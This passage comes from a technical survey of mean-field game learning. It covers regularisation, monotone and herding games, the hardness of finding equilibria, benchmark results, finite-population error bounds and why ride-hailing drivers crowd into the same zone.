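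The usual remedy is entropy regularisation. It adds a bonus $\delta H(\pi)$ to the reward, where the entropy $H$ is largest when the agent chooses completely at random. The best response becomes a softmax policy with temperature $\delta$, which changes gradually with the crowd. In the fishing game, a near-lake share of $m$ makes the near lake better by $6-8m$, so the new share is

$$m' = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(6-8m)/\delta\big)}.$$

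The slope of this curve is at most $2/\delta$ in size, so the map is a contraction when $\delta$ is above 2. But the bonus also changes the equilibrium:

| Temperature $\delta$ | Near-lake share at equilibrium | Exploitability under the real payoffs | Repeated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 | cycle |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.23 | cycle |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | converge |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.76 | converge |

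As the regularisation weight $\delta$ grows, the policy approaches a uniformly random choice of action. *Learning in Herding Mean Field Games* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats heavily regularised solutions as uninformative about the original game. It lists four learning methods that, under a contraction assumption, need between about $\epsilon^{-2}$ and $\epsilon^{-5}$ samples to get within $\epsilon$ of an equilibrium of the regularised game.

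In October 2026, Akbaş and colleagues published results that extend the contraction approach to agents that maximise their long-run average reward. Most earlier proofs limit the influence of the distant future with a discount factor or a finite horizon. Akbaş and colleagues instead use randomness in how agents move. They assume that every move has probability at least $\varepsilon$ of ending in a state drawn from one common distribution, whatever the agent's state and action and whatever the crowd does. In the stay-or-switch game, the random landings satisfy this assumption with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

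The map is then a contraction if $\delta$ exceeds an explicit threshold and the sensitivity constant of the transition probabilities is below $\varepsilon$. That constant limits how much these probabilities change with the agent's own state and action, as well as with the crowd. In the stay-or-switch game, the condition would hold only if agents landed at random more than two-thirds of the time. It suits agents who have little control over their movement, which does not naturally describe drivers.

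When the condition holds, Akbaş and colleagues can learn the equilibrium from a simulator that accepts any population as input. They freeze the population, learn the softmax action values by Q-learning, estimate the transition probabilities from fresh samples, update the population and repeat. With the same number of samples in each round, the error falls to a floor proportional to the inverse square root of that number. The error shrinks geometrically if the number of samples grows geometrically from round to round. The method has no actor, so it adds nothing to the guarantees for actor-critic learning.

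### Monotone games

Averaging over past rounds can stop the cycling without changing the game. Under fictitious play, agents respond to the average of all the populations so far instead of the latest one. Suppose the whole fishing fleet starts at the near lake. The best response is the far lake, so the average near-lake share falls to 0.5. The next two best responses are the near lake, and the average rises to 0.67 and then 0.75. After that the average keeps crossing 0.75, but in smaller and smaller steps, because each new round has less weight in the average.

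This works in the fishing game because boats avoid crowds. Suppose that the crowd does not affect how agents move, and that the reward is the sum of a part that depends on the agent's own state and action and a part $g(x,\mu)$ that depends on its state and the population. The game is monotone if, for any two populations,

$$\sum_x \big(g(x,\mu) - g(x,\nu)\big)\big(\mu(x) - \nu(x)\big) \le 0,$$

and strictly monotone if the sum is negative whenever the populations differ. In other words, places that gain people become less attractive on the whole. For fleets with 50 and 75 per cent of boats at the near lake, the sum is $(6-4)(0.5-0.75) = -0.5$.

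A strictly monotone game can have only one equilibrium population. In a one-step game, if $\mu$ and $\nu$ were two different equilibria, agents facing $\mu$ would earn at least as much by following $\mu$ as by following $\nu$, and agents facing $\nu$ would earn at least as much by following $\nu$ as by following $\mu$. Adding the two inequalities shows that the sum in the monotonicity condition is nonnegative, which contradicts strict monotonicity.

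The two standard methods for these games are fictitious play and online mirror descent. Online mirror descent adds up the action values from all rounds so far and applies a softmax to the total, so a single round cannot reverse everybody's choice. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, list convergence proofs for both methods, but for idealised versions that update continuously. Zeng and colleagues cite a sample-based form of mirror descent that needs about $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples in a strictly monotone game and reaches the equilibrium of the original game, not a regularised one.

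Monotonicity excludes games in which agents prefer to be where others are. It also excludes traffic in which crowding slows the cars, because the crowd then affects movement. Monotonicity guarantees that the equilibrium is unique, which other proofs assume, such as Zhou and colleagues' proof for their actor-critic flow.

### Herding games

Zeng and colleagues proved a guarantee for some games with many equilibria. Let $W(\pi) = J(\pi;\mu^\pi)$ be the average reward when everybody follows $\pi$. A game belongs to their herding class if there is a constant $\rho > 0$ such that, for any two policies,

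$$W(\pi) - W(\pi') \le \rho\,\big(J(\pi;\mu^\pi) - J(\pi';\mu^\pi)\big) + \kappa\,\lVert \pi - \pi' \rVert.$$

The left side is what everyone loses if they all switch from $\pi$ to $\pi'$. The bracket on the right is what one agent loses by switching alone. The number $\kappa$ measures how far the game is from the ideal, fully herding case, where $\kappa = 0$.

In a fully herding game, if one agent gains by switching to $\pi'$ alone, everyone gains when they all switch, by at least $\rho$ times that agent's gain. A policy with the highest possible average reward is therefore an equilibrium, since no agent can gain by deviating from it alone. The fishing game is not fully herding, because at its optimum a single boat gains by moving to the near lake, but all boats lose if they all move there.

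The basic example is a game whose reward is the share of the population in the agent's own state and whose transitions do not depend on the crowd. One agent following $\pi'$ in the population $\mu^\pi$ then earns $\sum_x \mu^{\pi'}(x)\,\mu^\pi(x)$ on average. With $\rho = 2$ and $\kappa = 0$, the herding condition reduces to

$$0 \le \sum_x \big(\mu^\pi(x) - \mu^{\pi'}(x)\big)^2,$$

which always holds. The monotonicity sum for this reward is the same sum of squares, which is positive whenever the populations differ, so the game is the reverse of a monotone one.

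Zeng and colleagues consider a version with two states, in which an agent reaches the state it aims for with probability 3/4. If everyone aims for the same state, three quarters of the population are there at any time, and aiming for it is the best response. This gives one equilibrium for each state. There are also infinitely many equilibria in which the population is split equally, because both states then give the same reward and nobody has a reason to change. Everyone receives a lower reward under the equal split. Their real-life example is countries choosing their carbon emissions, where emitting less than the average means forgoing production and emitting more damages a country's reputation.

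Their algorithm is called ASAC-MFG, for accelerated single-loop actor-critic. Many earlier methods have an inner loop that solves for a best response before each update of the population. ASAC-MFG instead follows one simulated agent and updates everything after each step:

1. The agent acts, and the simulator returns a reward and a next state computed for the current estimate of the population.
2. The actor's parameters move along a smoothed estimate of the policy gradient.
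3. The population estimate moves towards the states that the agent visits.
4. The critic updates its estimates of the value of each state and of the average reward.
5. The smoothed estimates for all these updates absorb a little of the newest sample.

Smoothing matters because the quantities depend on one another. Without it, noise in the critic passes directly into the actor's next update and from there into the population estimate, so all the steps must be small. Zeng and Doan (2024), in *Accelerated Multi-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, worked out how many samples are needed for a class of well-behaved problems. To reach a squared error of $\epsilon$, the standard method needs about $\epsilon^{-1.5}$ samples with two coupled quantities and $\epsilon^{-2}$ with three. With smoothed updates, about $\epsilon^{-1}$ is enough for any number of them.

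In ASAC-MFG, the actor learns most slowly, followed by the population estimate and then the critic, with the smoothing at least as fast as the critic. The step sizes all shrink as $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ counts the steps, and differ only by constant factors. The algorithms of Angiuli and colleagues had to update the population most slowly to reach an equilibrium. ASAC-MFG can update it faster than the actor and still aim at an equilibrium, because its policy gradient treats the population estimate as fixed and so ignores how the population would shift if everyone changed their policy.

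Zeng and colleagues prove that in a fully herding game, exploitability and the error in the population estimate both fall below $\epsilon$ after about $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore takes about 16 times as many samples. The bound applies to the best policy found so far, not the latest one, and a learner without a model of the game cannot easily tell which policy was best. If $\kappa$ is positive, an error proportional to $\sqrt{\kappa}$ remains.

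Any game whose rewards and transitions vary smoothly with the crowd belongs to the class if $\kappa$ is large enough. Zeng and colleagues present this as a guarantee of stability, but rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, so every policy satisfies the bound when $\kappa$ is large.

The proof relies on three further conditions:

- The agent's state must forget its starting point quickly under every policy.
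- Each policy must lead to a single population, which one can find by repeated updating.
- A policy at which the gradient vanishes must be a best response to its own population.

Zeng and colleagues derive the last of these by assuming that the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities, is uniformly positive in every direction. The softmax table in their algorithm cannot satisfy this assumption, because adding the same number to all the scores in a state does not change the policy.

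Restricting the assumption to directions that change the policy would not be enough either, because probabilities close to zero cause the same problem. In the fishing game, the derivative with respect to the near lake's score is $m(1-m)(6-8m)$. If only one boat in a thousand goes to the near lake, this is about 0.006, although a boat at the far lake would gain almost 6 by switching. The gradient can therefore be nearly zero far from an equilibrium. Zeng and colleagues note that a version with discounted rewards does not need the Fisher assumption as long as agents explore enough.

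Zeng and colleagues tested ASAC-MFG on three random games with 10 states and 10 actions: one fully herding, one with the reward reversed so that agents avoid crowds, and one whose transitions depend on the crowd. They also tested it on a small beach game in which agents want to be near a bar but not in a crowd. The algorithm converged in all four, so full herding may not be necessary for convergence. It was also faster than an earlier method run without regularisation. With heavy regularisation, the earlier method did not reach the original equilibrium. But the equilibria of the random games were unknown, so Zeng and colleagues judged the policies in those games by the size of the gradient, which can be misleading for the reason above.

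### Why no method covers every game

A general method would have to work when rewards and transitions are only assumed to be Lipschitz, meaning that they change at most in proportion to a change in the population. An equilibrium always exists under this assumption, but Yardim and colleagues prove that finding one is PPAD-complete.

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though it may be very hard to find. Its defining problem is set in an enormous network of one-way links, where each point has at most one link in and one link out. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end. Another end must exist because a path through finitely many points has to stop somewhere. Following the path always leads to it, but that could take about $10^{30}$ steps if each point has a 100-digit binary label.

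A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class PPAD and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. A fast algorithm for one complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. Researchers have found none and conjecture that none exists. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is also PPAD-complete.

One of Yardim and colleagues' proofs turns any two-player game into a two-step mean-field game. For the two cars at the intersection, half the population starts in the role of the first car and half in the role of the second. In the first step, each agent chooses to yield or rush and moves to a state that records its choice. In the second step, it receives the payoff that this choice would earn on average against the other half of the population. An equilibrium of this mean-field game gives a Nash equilibrium for the two cars, in which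 each car's probability of rushing is the share of its half that rushes. The two-car game is easy to solve, but the same construction works for games with thousands of actions, so making the population infinite does not make the underlying problem easier.

Even very simple games can be hard, since the rewards in this construction are linear in the population and the population does not affect movement. For linear rewards, the proof covers only algorithms that must reach any accuracy they are given, so a fast method for rough answers may still exist. With more complicated Lipschitz rewards, solving two-step games is PPAD-complete even for some fixed accuracy.

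Yardim and colleagues prove that when the crowd does affect movement, even finding a population that a fixed policy keeps unchanged is PPAD-complete. The proof for ASAC-MFG avoids this problem by assuming that each policy leads to a single population that repeated updating can reach.

These results assume that the rules of the game are fully known, so more data or a better simulator would not remove the difficulty. But they describe the hardest games in the class, and a typical game may be much easier.

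### How algorithms behave on test games

Magnino and colleagues built Bench-MFG to show how solvers behave inside and outside the classes with guarantees. It covers games with finitely many states whose population has settled, and each class has at least one simple example:

| Class | Game | What agents face |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | Move forward | Cells further along a line pay more, whoever else is there |
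| Contractive | Stay or switch | Switching costs more than avoiding a crowd can gain |
| Monotone | Beach bar | The centre is attractive, but crowded cells cost more |
| Not monotone | Two beach bars | Two cells are attractive, and crowded cells pay more |
| Potential | Four rooms | Crowded cells cost more on a grid with walls and doors |
| Cyclic | Rock, paper, scissors | A state pays the share of the population it beats minus the share that beats it |
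| Crowd affects movement | Epidemic, blocked grid | Infection depends on how many are infected, and dense cells are hard to enter |

They also generate random games, called MF-Garnets. The generator draws a table of transitions and a table of rewards, and then random coefficients that determine how the population alters them. The effect of the crowd is either additive, so that it shifts a transition probability or reward, or multiplicative, so that it scales them. The average final exploitability over ten random games of each type was:

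| Random games (effect on movement, effect on reward) | Repeated best response | Fictitious play | Mirror descent | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 states (additive, multiplicative) | 1.65 | 0.62 | 2.31 | 0.23 |
| 5 states (multiplicative, multiplicative) | 0.073 | 0.012 | 1.01 | 0.18 |
| 25 states (additive, additive) | 0.0010 | 0.0026 | 1.44 | 3.86 |
| 25 states (multiplicative, additive) | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | 1.47 | 4.02 |

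Magnino and colleagues introduced the particle swarm, a search method in which many candidate policies move around and are drawn towards the best ones found so far.

Fictitious play did well on all four types, and it also converged on hand-made games that are not monotone, where no theorem applies. Mirror descent often reached low exploitability on the hand-made games, especially rock, paper, scissors, but it needed careful tuning and was among the weakest methods on the random games. The curves for the hand-made games show each method with its best settings, which favours methods that depend on tuning.

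Repeated best response cycles in the fishing game, but it solved the larger random games almost exactly. A likely reason is that a population spread over 25 states averages out the random coefficients, so the crowd hardly changes anyone's best choice. Large random games may therefore be easier than small games designed around a conflict. Magnino and colleagues recommend always running repeated best response first, since a game it solves in a few rounds does not need a more sophisticated method.

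We cannot tell from an exploitability near zero which equilibrium a population has reached. In the game with two beach bars, agents like to be near a bar and gain from company, so the whole population can gather at either bar, and both outcomes are equilibria. In the experiment, mirror descent and the particle swarm ended at different ones. The two bars are mirror images, so the choice makes no difference to anyone's reward here, but it could in a game where one bar was better.

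Bench-MFG mostly tests solvers that know the rules and compute values exactly, so its results are weak evidence about actor-critic learners, which work from noisy samples. The exception is a preliminary comparison on the beach bar game, which replaced the exact best responses in fictitious play with two standard single-agent learners, one of them the actor-critic method PPO. Both ended with exploitability similar to that of the exact version, though they behaved differently along the way. This is encouraging for a small monotone game, where theory already predicts that fictitious play converges, but it does not test an actor, a critic and a population estimate that all learn at once.

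## How far the equilibrium holds for a finite population

A mean-field equilibrium is exact only for an infinite population, where the share of agents taking an action equals the probability that the policy gives to it. When $N$ agents follow the same policy, the shares differ slightly from these probabilities, so the policy's exploitability in the $N$-agent game may be above zero.

### The cost of choosing at random

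Suppose 100 drivers choose at the same moment between a zone with 20 ride requests and a zone with 80, and every request pays the same fare. In the infinite version of this game, a fifth of the drivers go to the smaller zone and everybody gets a passenger. With 100 drivers who each pick the smaller zone with probability 0.2, the number $X$ arriving there is binomial, with mean 20 and standard deviation $\sqrt{100 \times 0.2 \times 0.8} = 4$. The split is perfect on average, but exactly 20 drivers arrive only about one time in ten. The expected number of unserved requests in the smaller zone is

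$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(20 - X,\, 0)\big] = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\,|X - 20| \approx 0.4 \times 4 = 1.6.$$

The first step holds because surpluses and shortfalls balance on average, and the second uses the normal approximation. When too many drivers enter the smaller zone, the larger one has too few, which leaves another 1.6 requests unserved on average. In total, about 3.2 per cent of requests go unserved, and the same number of drivers end up without a passenger.

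The policy is also no longer an equilibrium. A driver gets a passenger with probability 0.92 in the smaller zone and 0.98 in the larger one, since the same surplus of drivers leaves a larger share of them without a passenger where there are fewer requests. A driver who always picks the larger zone therefore earns about 0.012 of a fare more than one who follows the shared policy. With 100 times as many drivers and requests, the share of unserved requests and the gain from deviating both fall by a factor of ten.

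Assigned roles remove both errors at any population size. If 20 particular drivers always go to the smaller zone and the other 80 to the larger one, every request is served and no driver can do better. But this requires a way to distinguish the drivers, such as identity numbers or a dispatcher's instructions. Drivers who learn separately would also have to settle on the same assignment, and there are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ ways to choose the 20.

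### How the error shrinks with more agents

Yardim and colleagues bound the exploitability of a mean-field equilibrium policy in a game of $H$ steps whose rewards and transitions are Lipschitz. Let $L$ be the largest factor by which one step can increase the difference between two populations that follow the same policy. A finite population starts out about $1/\sqrt N$ away from the predicted distribution. Each step multiplies the existing error by at most $L$, and the agents' random moves add a new error of about the same size as the first. Ignoring constants, the error after $h$ steps is at most

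$$\frac{1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^h}{\sqrt N}.$$

This error changes the rewards of agents who keep to the policy and of any agent who deviates. Adding up the changes over the whole game gives an exploitability of at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{H^2\,(1 - L^H)}{(1-L)\sqrt N}\right) \text{ if } L \neq 1, \qquad O\!\left(\frac{H^3}{\sqrt N}\right) \text{ if } L = 1.$$

One agent's effect on the crowd is only of order $1/N$, so it adds little to the bound. Halving the bound takes four times as many agents.

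The size of $L$ matters more than the size of the population. With 10,000 agents, $1/\sqrt N$ is 0.01. After ten steps, the bound on the population error is 0.11 if $L = 1$ and about 20 if $L = 2$. The second bound is useless because two distributions cannot be more than 2 apart on the scale used here.

### When small imbalances grow

Yardim and colleagues construct a game in which the error grows exponentially, so the exponential bound is not just the result of a crude proof.

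Each agent starts on the left or the right with equal probability and chooses action A or B. One step later it receives a reward, and then all agents move again. If a share $x$ of the agents was on the left, each agent goes left next with probability

$$\omega(x) = \tfrac12 + 8\,\big(x - \tfrac12\big),$$

cut off at 0 and 1. The game has six states, because four extra ones record each agent's side and choice between moves. An infinite population stays evenly split forever. A finite one starts with a small imbalance, which each move multiplies by about eight. The table follows an initial imbalance of one standard deviation, ignoring the new noise at each move:

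| Step | Infinite population | 10,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% on the left | 50.5% | 50.05% |
| 2 | 50% | 54% | 50.4% |
| 4 | 50% | 82% | 53.2% |
| 6 | 50% | 100% | 75.6% |
| 8 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Increasing the number of agents a hundredfold delays the collapse by only two steps. Once all agents are on one side, they stay there, and they cannot prevent this because their actions do not affect how they move.

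The main reward for A depends on the share of agents on the agent's own side, and the main reward for B depends on the share on the other side, each divided by the larger share. When the population is evenly split, both actions give the full main reward, and a small bonus for the less popular action makes choosing A and B with equal probability the only equilibrium of the infinite game. After the collapse, A still gives the full main reward but B gives none, so the equilibrium policy earns about half as much as always choosing A. This loss repeats every two steps, so the total loss is proportional to $H$.

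Yardim and colleagues prove that, with $N$ agents and $H$ steps, either $N$ is at least of order $2^H$ or the exploitability is at least of order $H$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so an exploitability of order $H$ is the largest possible, up to a constant factor. For a game of 30 steps, $2^{30}$ is about a billion agents.

Yardim and colleagues note that a simple policy does well in the finite game over long horizons. It is the same at every step, and its exploitability per step is at most of order $(\log N)/H$. The infinite model fails here because it predicts an even split that a finite crowd cannot maintain, and its equilibrium policy does not depend on where the other agents actually are. *Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discrete Finite-Player and Mean-Field Games* (2025) defines a finite-player equilibrium in which all players share one rule. The rule depends on the time, the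 player's own state and the actual distribution of the others, and it must be a best response from every such situation. In the left-right game, such a rule could switch to A as soon as the crowd collapsed. However, it needs a larger input and agents that can observe the crowd while they act.

### Stationary games and patient agents

In a stationary game, the population distribution stays fixed and agents discount future rewards by $\gamma$. Yardim and colleagues show that if the population update never moves two distributions further apart, the exploitability of the mean-field equilibrium among $N$ agents is at most of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3}/\sqrt N$. The factor $(1-\gamma)^{-3}$ is 1,000 at $\gamma = 0.9$, so the guarantee is weak for moderate populations.

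If the update can increase differences, even the rate $1/\sqrt N$ may be lost. For any $\gamma$ above about 0.71, a variant of the left-right game has an exploitability of at least order

$$N^{-\log_2(1/\gamma)} = \gamma^{\log_2 N}.$$

The right-hand form explains the rate. An imbalance of $1/\sqrt N$ that doubles every two steps reaches full size after about $\log_2 N$ steps, and $\gamma^{\log_2 N}$ is the weight an agent puts on rewards that many steps ahead. At $\gamma = 0.9$, going from 100 agents to a million reduces this lower bound only by a factor of four, from about 0.50 to 0.12, whereas $1/\sqrt N$ would fall by a factor of 100. More patient agents, with larger $\gamma$, care more about what happens after the collapse, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is still about 0.82 with a million agents.

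### What an application needs

Real problems avoid exponential error if the horizon is short or if the crowd does not affect how agents move. In the second case, only new noise can increase the population error from one step to the next, so $L$ is at most 1. Most convergence proofs for monotone games assume that the crowd does not affect how agents move.

Crowd-dependent movement is also harmless if it does not increase differences between crowds. In Shou and Di's model, a driver who finds a passenger ends up at the passenger's destination, so competition affects where drivers go. If 24 drivers enter a zone with 20 requests, 20 leave with passengers and four stay. One extra driver adds only one to either the number who leave or the number who stay, so for a fixed policy the differences between two crowds don't grow. The risk is greater on a street that lets fewer cars through once it is overfull,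 because a few extra cars slow the queue and the slower queue collects more cars.

No single agent may have much influence either. Yardim and He (2024), in *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, require that there be no dominant players, meaning that each agent changes the others' rewards and movements by at most an amount of order $1/N$. For example, a lorry that can block the only bridge violates this condition.

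The bounds also assume that agents move independently given the current crowd. A storm that changes every driver's journey at once does not average out, however many drivers there are. Carmona and Laurière point out that such common randomness keeps agents correlated even in the infinite limit. The predicted distribution is then random, and a good policy has to respond to the storm.

### Agents who are not alike

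According to *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games beyond Perfect Homogeneity* (2025), proofs that an infinite game approximates a finite one rely on the players being identical and anonymous. Yardim and He measure how much is lost when they are only approximately so. They average the rewards and transitions of all $N$ agents to obtain one mean-field game. The number $\alpha$ is the largest difference between any agent's transition probabilities and the average, and $\beta$ is the same for rewards. If every agent follows the equilibrium policy of the averaged game, the exploitability is at most of order

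$$\frac{H^2(1-L^H)}{1-L}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N} + \alpha\right) + \beta H.$$

Differences in movement therefore act like sampling noise that does not shrink as the population grows. Ignoring constants, the guarantee at $\alpha = 0.1$ is no better than it would be for 100 identical agents. Differences in rewards only add up over the steps.

Averaging can also hide a useful way to divide the work. Suppose 50 of 100 drivers live in the north and 50 in the south, each half of the city has 50 requests, and each driver values being near home at \$2. In the averaged game both halves are equally attractive, so the shared policy picks each with probability 0.5. About four requests go unserved, and each driver could gain about \$1 by always heading home. If northern and southern drivers are separate types with their own policies, everyone heads home and all 100 requests are served. The types act as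 assigned roles, which removes both the random split and the averaging error.

Dividing the agents into more types does not always give a better guarantee, because each type is a smaller population. *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (Cont and Hu, 2025) bounds the error for any division into types, with one term for the finite size of the types and another for the differences within them. In one example, firms in a market make the same product but pay different prices for raw material. With two equally common prices, treating the firms as two types multiplies the first term by $\sqrt{0.5} + \sqrt{0.5} \approx 1.41$ and eliminates the second. As the number of firms $N$ grows, the first term shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ and the second does not shrink, so two types give the better guarantee in a large enough market. Doubling the price difference reduces the market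 size needed for this by a factor of four.

When agents' characteristics vary continuously, the best grouping for a large population is close to K-means clustering, which puts similar agents together. If one characteristic is spread evenly over a range and the states and actions are finite, the within-group term falls as $1/K$ with $K$ groups, while the finite-size term rises as $\sqrt{K/N}$. The two terms balance when $K$ grows as the cube root of $N$, so a population a thousand times larger should be split into only ten times as many groups. Cont and Hu bound the average exploitability, so a few unusual agents could still gain a lot by deviating.

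The extreme case is a separate policy for every agent, which removes the error from averaging but gives up the shared training data. Yardim and He compared this with one shared policy in a game of rock, paper, scissors with 2,000 agents and an epidemic game with 1,000, where $\beta$ was about 0.1. The separate policies had difficulty converging, while the shared one quickly reached low exploitability. In a third test, 1,000 simulated taxis differed in their preferred regions and tolerance for crowds. One shared network earned more than versions that also received each taxi's identity, and 1,000 separate networks did worst.

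A network that receives the identity can represent everything the shared one can, including assigned roles, so its lower reward came from the difficulty of training it. However, the taxi comparison measured average reward, not exploitability, and the differences in the other two games were mild. These results support sharing a policy among agents who are nearly alike, but they provide little evidence about populations as divided as the northern and southern drivers.

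Yardim and He also prove that the shared policy can be learned from a simulator of the $N$ agents, without a model of the infinite game. In monotone games this takes about $\epsilon^{-6}$ simulated episodes, regardless of $N$. But their method adds an entropy bonus with weight $\tau$, and the resulting error bound is $\tau$ plus the errors from finite size and heterogeneity divided by $\tau$. With 10,000 identical agents, the finite-size error is 0.01, so the bound is at least $0.01/0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$ at the best choice, $\tau = 0.1$, ignoring constants. The guarantee for learning the policy is therefore much weaker than the guarantee for an equilibrium that has already been computed.

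## Why every driver heads for the same zone

An equilibrium can be poor even when nobody chooses at random and the mean-field approximation introduces no error. Shou and Di illustrate this with two ride-hailing games, one with two drivers and one with a hundred. In both, every driver heads for the same zone with certainty, no driver can gain by switching, and passengers in another zone get no car.

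### Two drivers and two requests

The city is a square of four zones, with an idle driver in each of two opposite corners. One time step later, a request worth \$7 appears in one of the other corners and a request worth \$3 in the last. Each driver can reach either request in one step, and both choose at the same moment. If they enter the same zone, the platform gives the request to one of them at random. Their expected earnings, with the first driver's listed first, are:

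| | Second driver enters the \$7 zone | Second driver enters the \$3 zone |
|---|---|---|
| First driver enters the \$7 zone | 3.50, 3.50 | 7, 3 |
| First driver enters the \$3 zone | 3, 7 | 1.50, 1.50 |

If the other driver enters the \$7 zone, following is worth \$3.50 and going to the \$3 zone is worth \$3. If the other driver enters the \$3 zone, the \$7 zone is worth \$7 and the \$3 zone \$1.50. The \$7 zone is the dominant choice because it is better whatever the other driver does, so the only equilibrium has both drivers there. They serve one of the two requests and earn \$7 between them, instead of the \$10 they would earn by splitting up.

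Unlike mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, splitting up leaves one driver worse off on any single occasion, because the driver who takes the \$3 request would have expected \$3.50 in the crowd. But drivers who took turns in the \$7 zone would average \$5 each. Even without coordinating, they could average \$3.95 each, more than in the crowd, if each entered the \$7 zone with probability 0.7. That is not an equilibrium, because a driver who always entered the \$7 zone while the other followed the policy would average \$4.55.

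### A hundred drivers

The larger game has the same layout, with 50 drivers in each starting corner. Fifty requests worth \$10 appear in one zone and twenty worth \$4.90 in the other, so there are 30 more drivers than requests.

If all 100 drivers enter the \$10 zone, each has an even chance of a fare and expects to earn \$5. A driver who switched to the other zone would be sure of a fare, but it would pay only \$4.90, so nobody has a reason to leave. Half the drivers earn nothing, and the 20 passengers in the other zone get no car. In total, the drivers serve 50 of the 70 requests, or 71.4 per cent, and earn \$500 instead of the \$598 they could earn by serving every request in both zones.

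The \$10 zone is again the dominant choice, because it pays at least \$5 on average even when every driver is there, and the other zone never pays more than \$4.90.

### Average and marginal returns

The total depends on how many drivers enter the \$10 zone:

| Drivers in the \$10 zone | Expected pay there | Expected pay in the other zone | Total fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | \$10.00 | \$1.96 | \$598 |
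| 80 | \$6.25 | \$4.90 | \$598 |
| 90 | \$5.56 | \$4.90 | \$549 |
| 99 | \$5.05 | \$4.90 | \$504.90 |
| 100 | \$5.00 | none there | \$500 |

Any split with 50 to 80 drivers in the \$10 zone serves every request. Each driver beyond 80 leaves one passenger in the \$4.90 zone without a car.

Suppose the drivers are split 80 to 20 and one of the 20 switches to the \$10 zone. That driver's expected pay rises from \$4.90 to $500/81 \approx \$6.17$, a gain of \$1.27. But the zone already had 80 drivers for 50 requests, so the newcomer adds no fares. That \$6.17 comes from the other 80 drivers, who each lose about 8 cents. Together, the drivers earn \$4.90 less, because nobody now collects the fare the newcomer would have earned in the other zone.

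In general, $n$ drivers in a zone with $D$ requests at fare $f$ earn $R(n) = f \min(n, D)$ between them. One driver's expected pay is the average return,

$$\frac{R(n)}{n} = f \min\!\Big(1, \frac{D}{n}\Big),$$

while the amount that one more driver adds is the marginal return, $R(n+1) - R(n)$. This equals $f$ as long as the zone has requests to spare and zero once it is full. Selfish drivers move to the zone with the higher average return, but the total is highest when drivers go where the marginal return is higher. With 80 or more drivers in the \$10 zone, the average return there is at least \$5 and the marginal return is zero. In the other zone, both are \$4.90 as long as a passenger is waiting.

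A driver who learns from their own fares learns the average return. A fleet operator can build the same incentive into training without meaning to. *Efficient Collaborative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Fleet Management* (2018) aims to maximise the total value of the orders a platform serves, but it rewards each vehicle with the average revenue of all vehicles that arrive in the same grid cell. This averages out luck, but a vehicle that enters a full cell still receives credit for fares the others would have earned anyway. Unless another part of the method corrects for this, the vehicles have the same incentive to crowd as independent drivers.

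The same thing happens outside transport wherever agents split a fixed prize. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026) studies searchers who each open one box and share the prize equally if several find it. Suppose two searchers know that the prize is in the first box with probability 0.6 and in the second with probability 0.25. Both open the first box, because half of 0.6 is more than the 0.25 either would expect from opening the second. They find the prize 60 per cent of the time, whereas they would find it 85 per cent of the time if they opened different boxes.

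### Complete and partial crowding

Let $N$ drivers choose between a richer zone, with $D_1$ requests at fare $f_1$, and a poorer zone, with $D_2$ requests at fare $f_2$. If everybody is in the richer zone, a driver who leaves gets $f_2$ for certain. Complete crowding is therefore an equilibrium when

$$\frac{f_1 D_1}{N} \ge f_2.$$

When every driver heads for the richer zone, they leave money uncollected if $N$ is greater than $D_1$, because that zone then has more drivers than it needs. This holds in both games, since 3.50 is more than 3 and 5 is more than 4.90.

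If the condition fails, some drivers move to the poorer zone. As long as it has passengers to spare, it pays $f_2$, so drivers stop leaving the richer zone when the average return there has risen to $f_2$. That happens when the number of drivers in the richer zone is

$$n_1 = \frac{f_1 D_1}{f_2}.$$

This is still more than $D_1$, so the crowding is only partial but continues to waste drivers. It stops costing anything when the drivers who leave are enough to serve the poorer zone, which requires

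$$N \ge \frac{f_1 D_1}{f_2} + D_2.$$

With that many drivers, both zones are full and drivers divide in proportion to the total fares in each.

The table keeps the 100 drivers and varies the lower fare, rounding to whole drivers:

| Lower fare | Drivers in the \$10 zone | Drivers in the other zone | Requests served | Fares earned | Fares missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$1.00 | 100 | 0 | 71.4% | \$500 | \$20 |
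| \$4.90 | 100 | 0 | 71.4% | \$500 | \$98 |
| \$5.50 | 90 | 10 | 85.7% | \$555 | \$55 |
| \$6.00 | 83 | 17 | 95.7% | \$602 | \$18 |
| \$6.25 | 80 | 20 | 100% | \$625 | \$0 |
| \$7.00 | 78 | 22 | 100% | \$640 | \$0 |

The missed fares rise as the lower fare increases to \$5, then fall quickly. Shou and Di's lower fare of \$4.90 is just below that point, so the loss in their example is close to the largest that any lower fare could cause with these numbers of drivers and requests.

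The loss also depends on the number of drivers. At the original fares, no money is lost with up to 50 drivers, because each serves a \$10 request. With 51 to 102 drivers, all of them enter the \$10 zone. With 103 to 121, a few go to the other zone, but too few to serve all its requests. With 122 or more, drivers serve every request, although at least 52 of them find no passenger.

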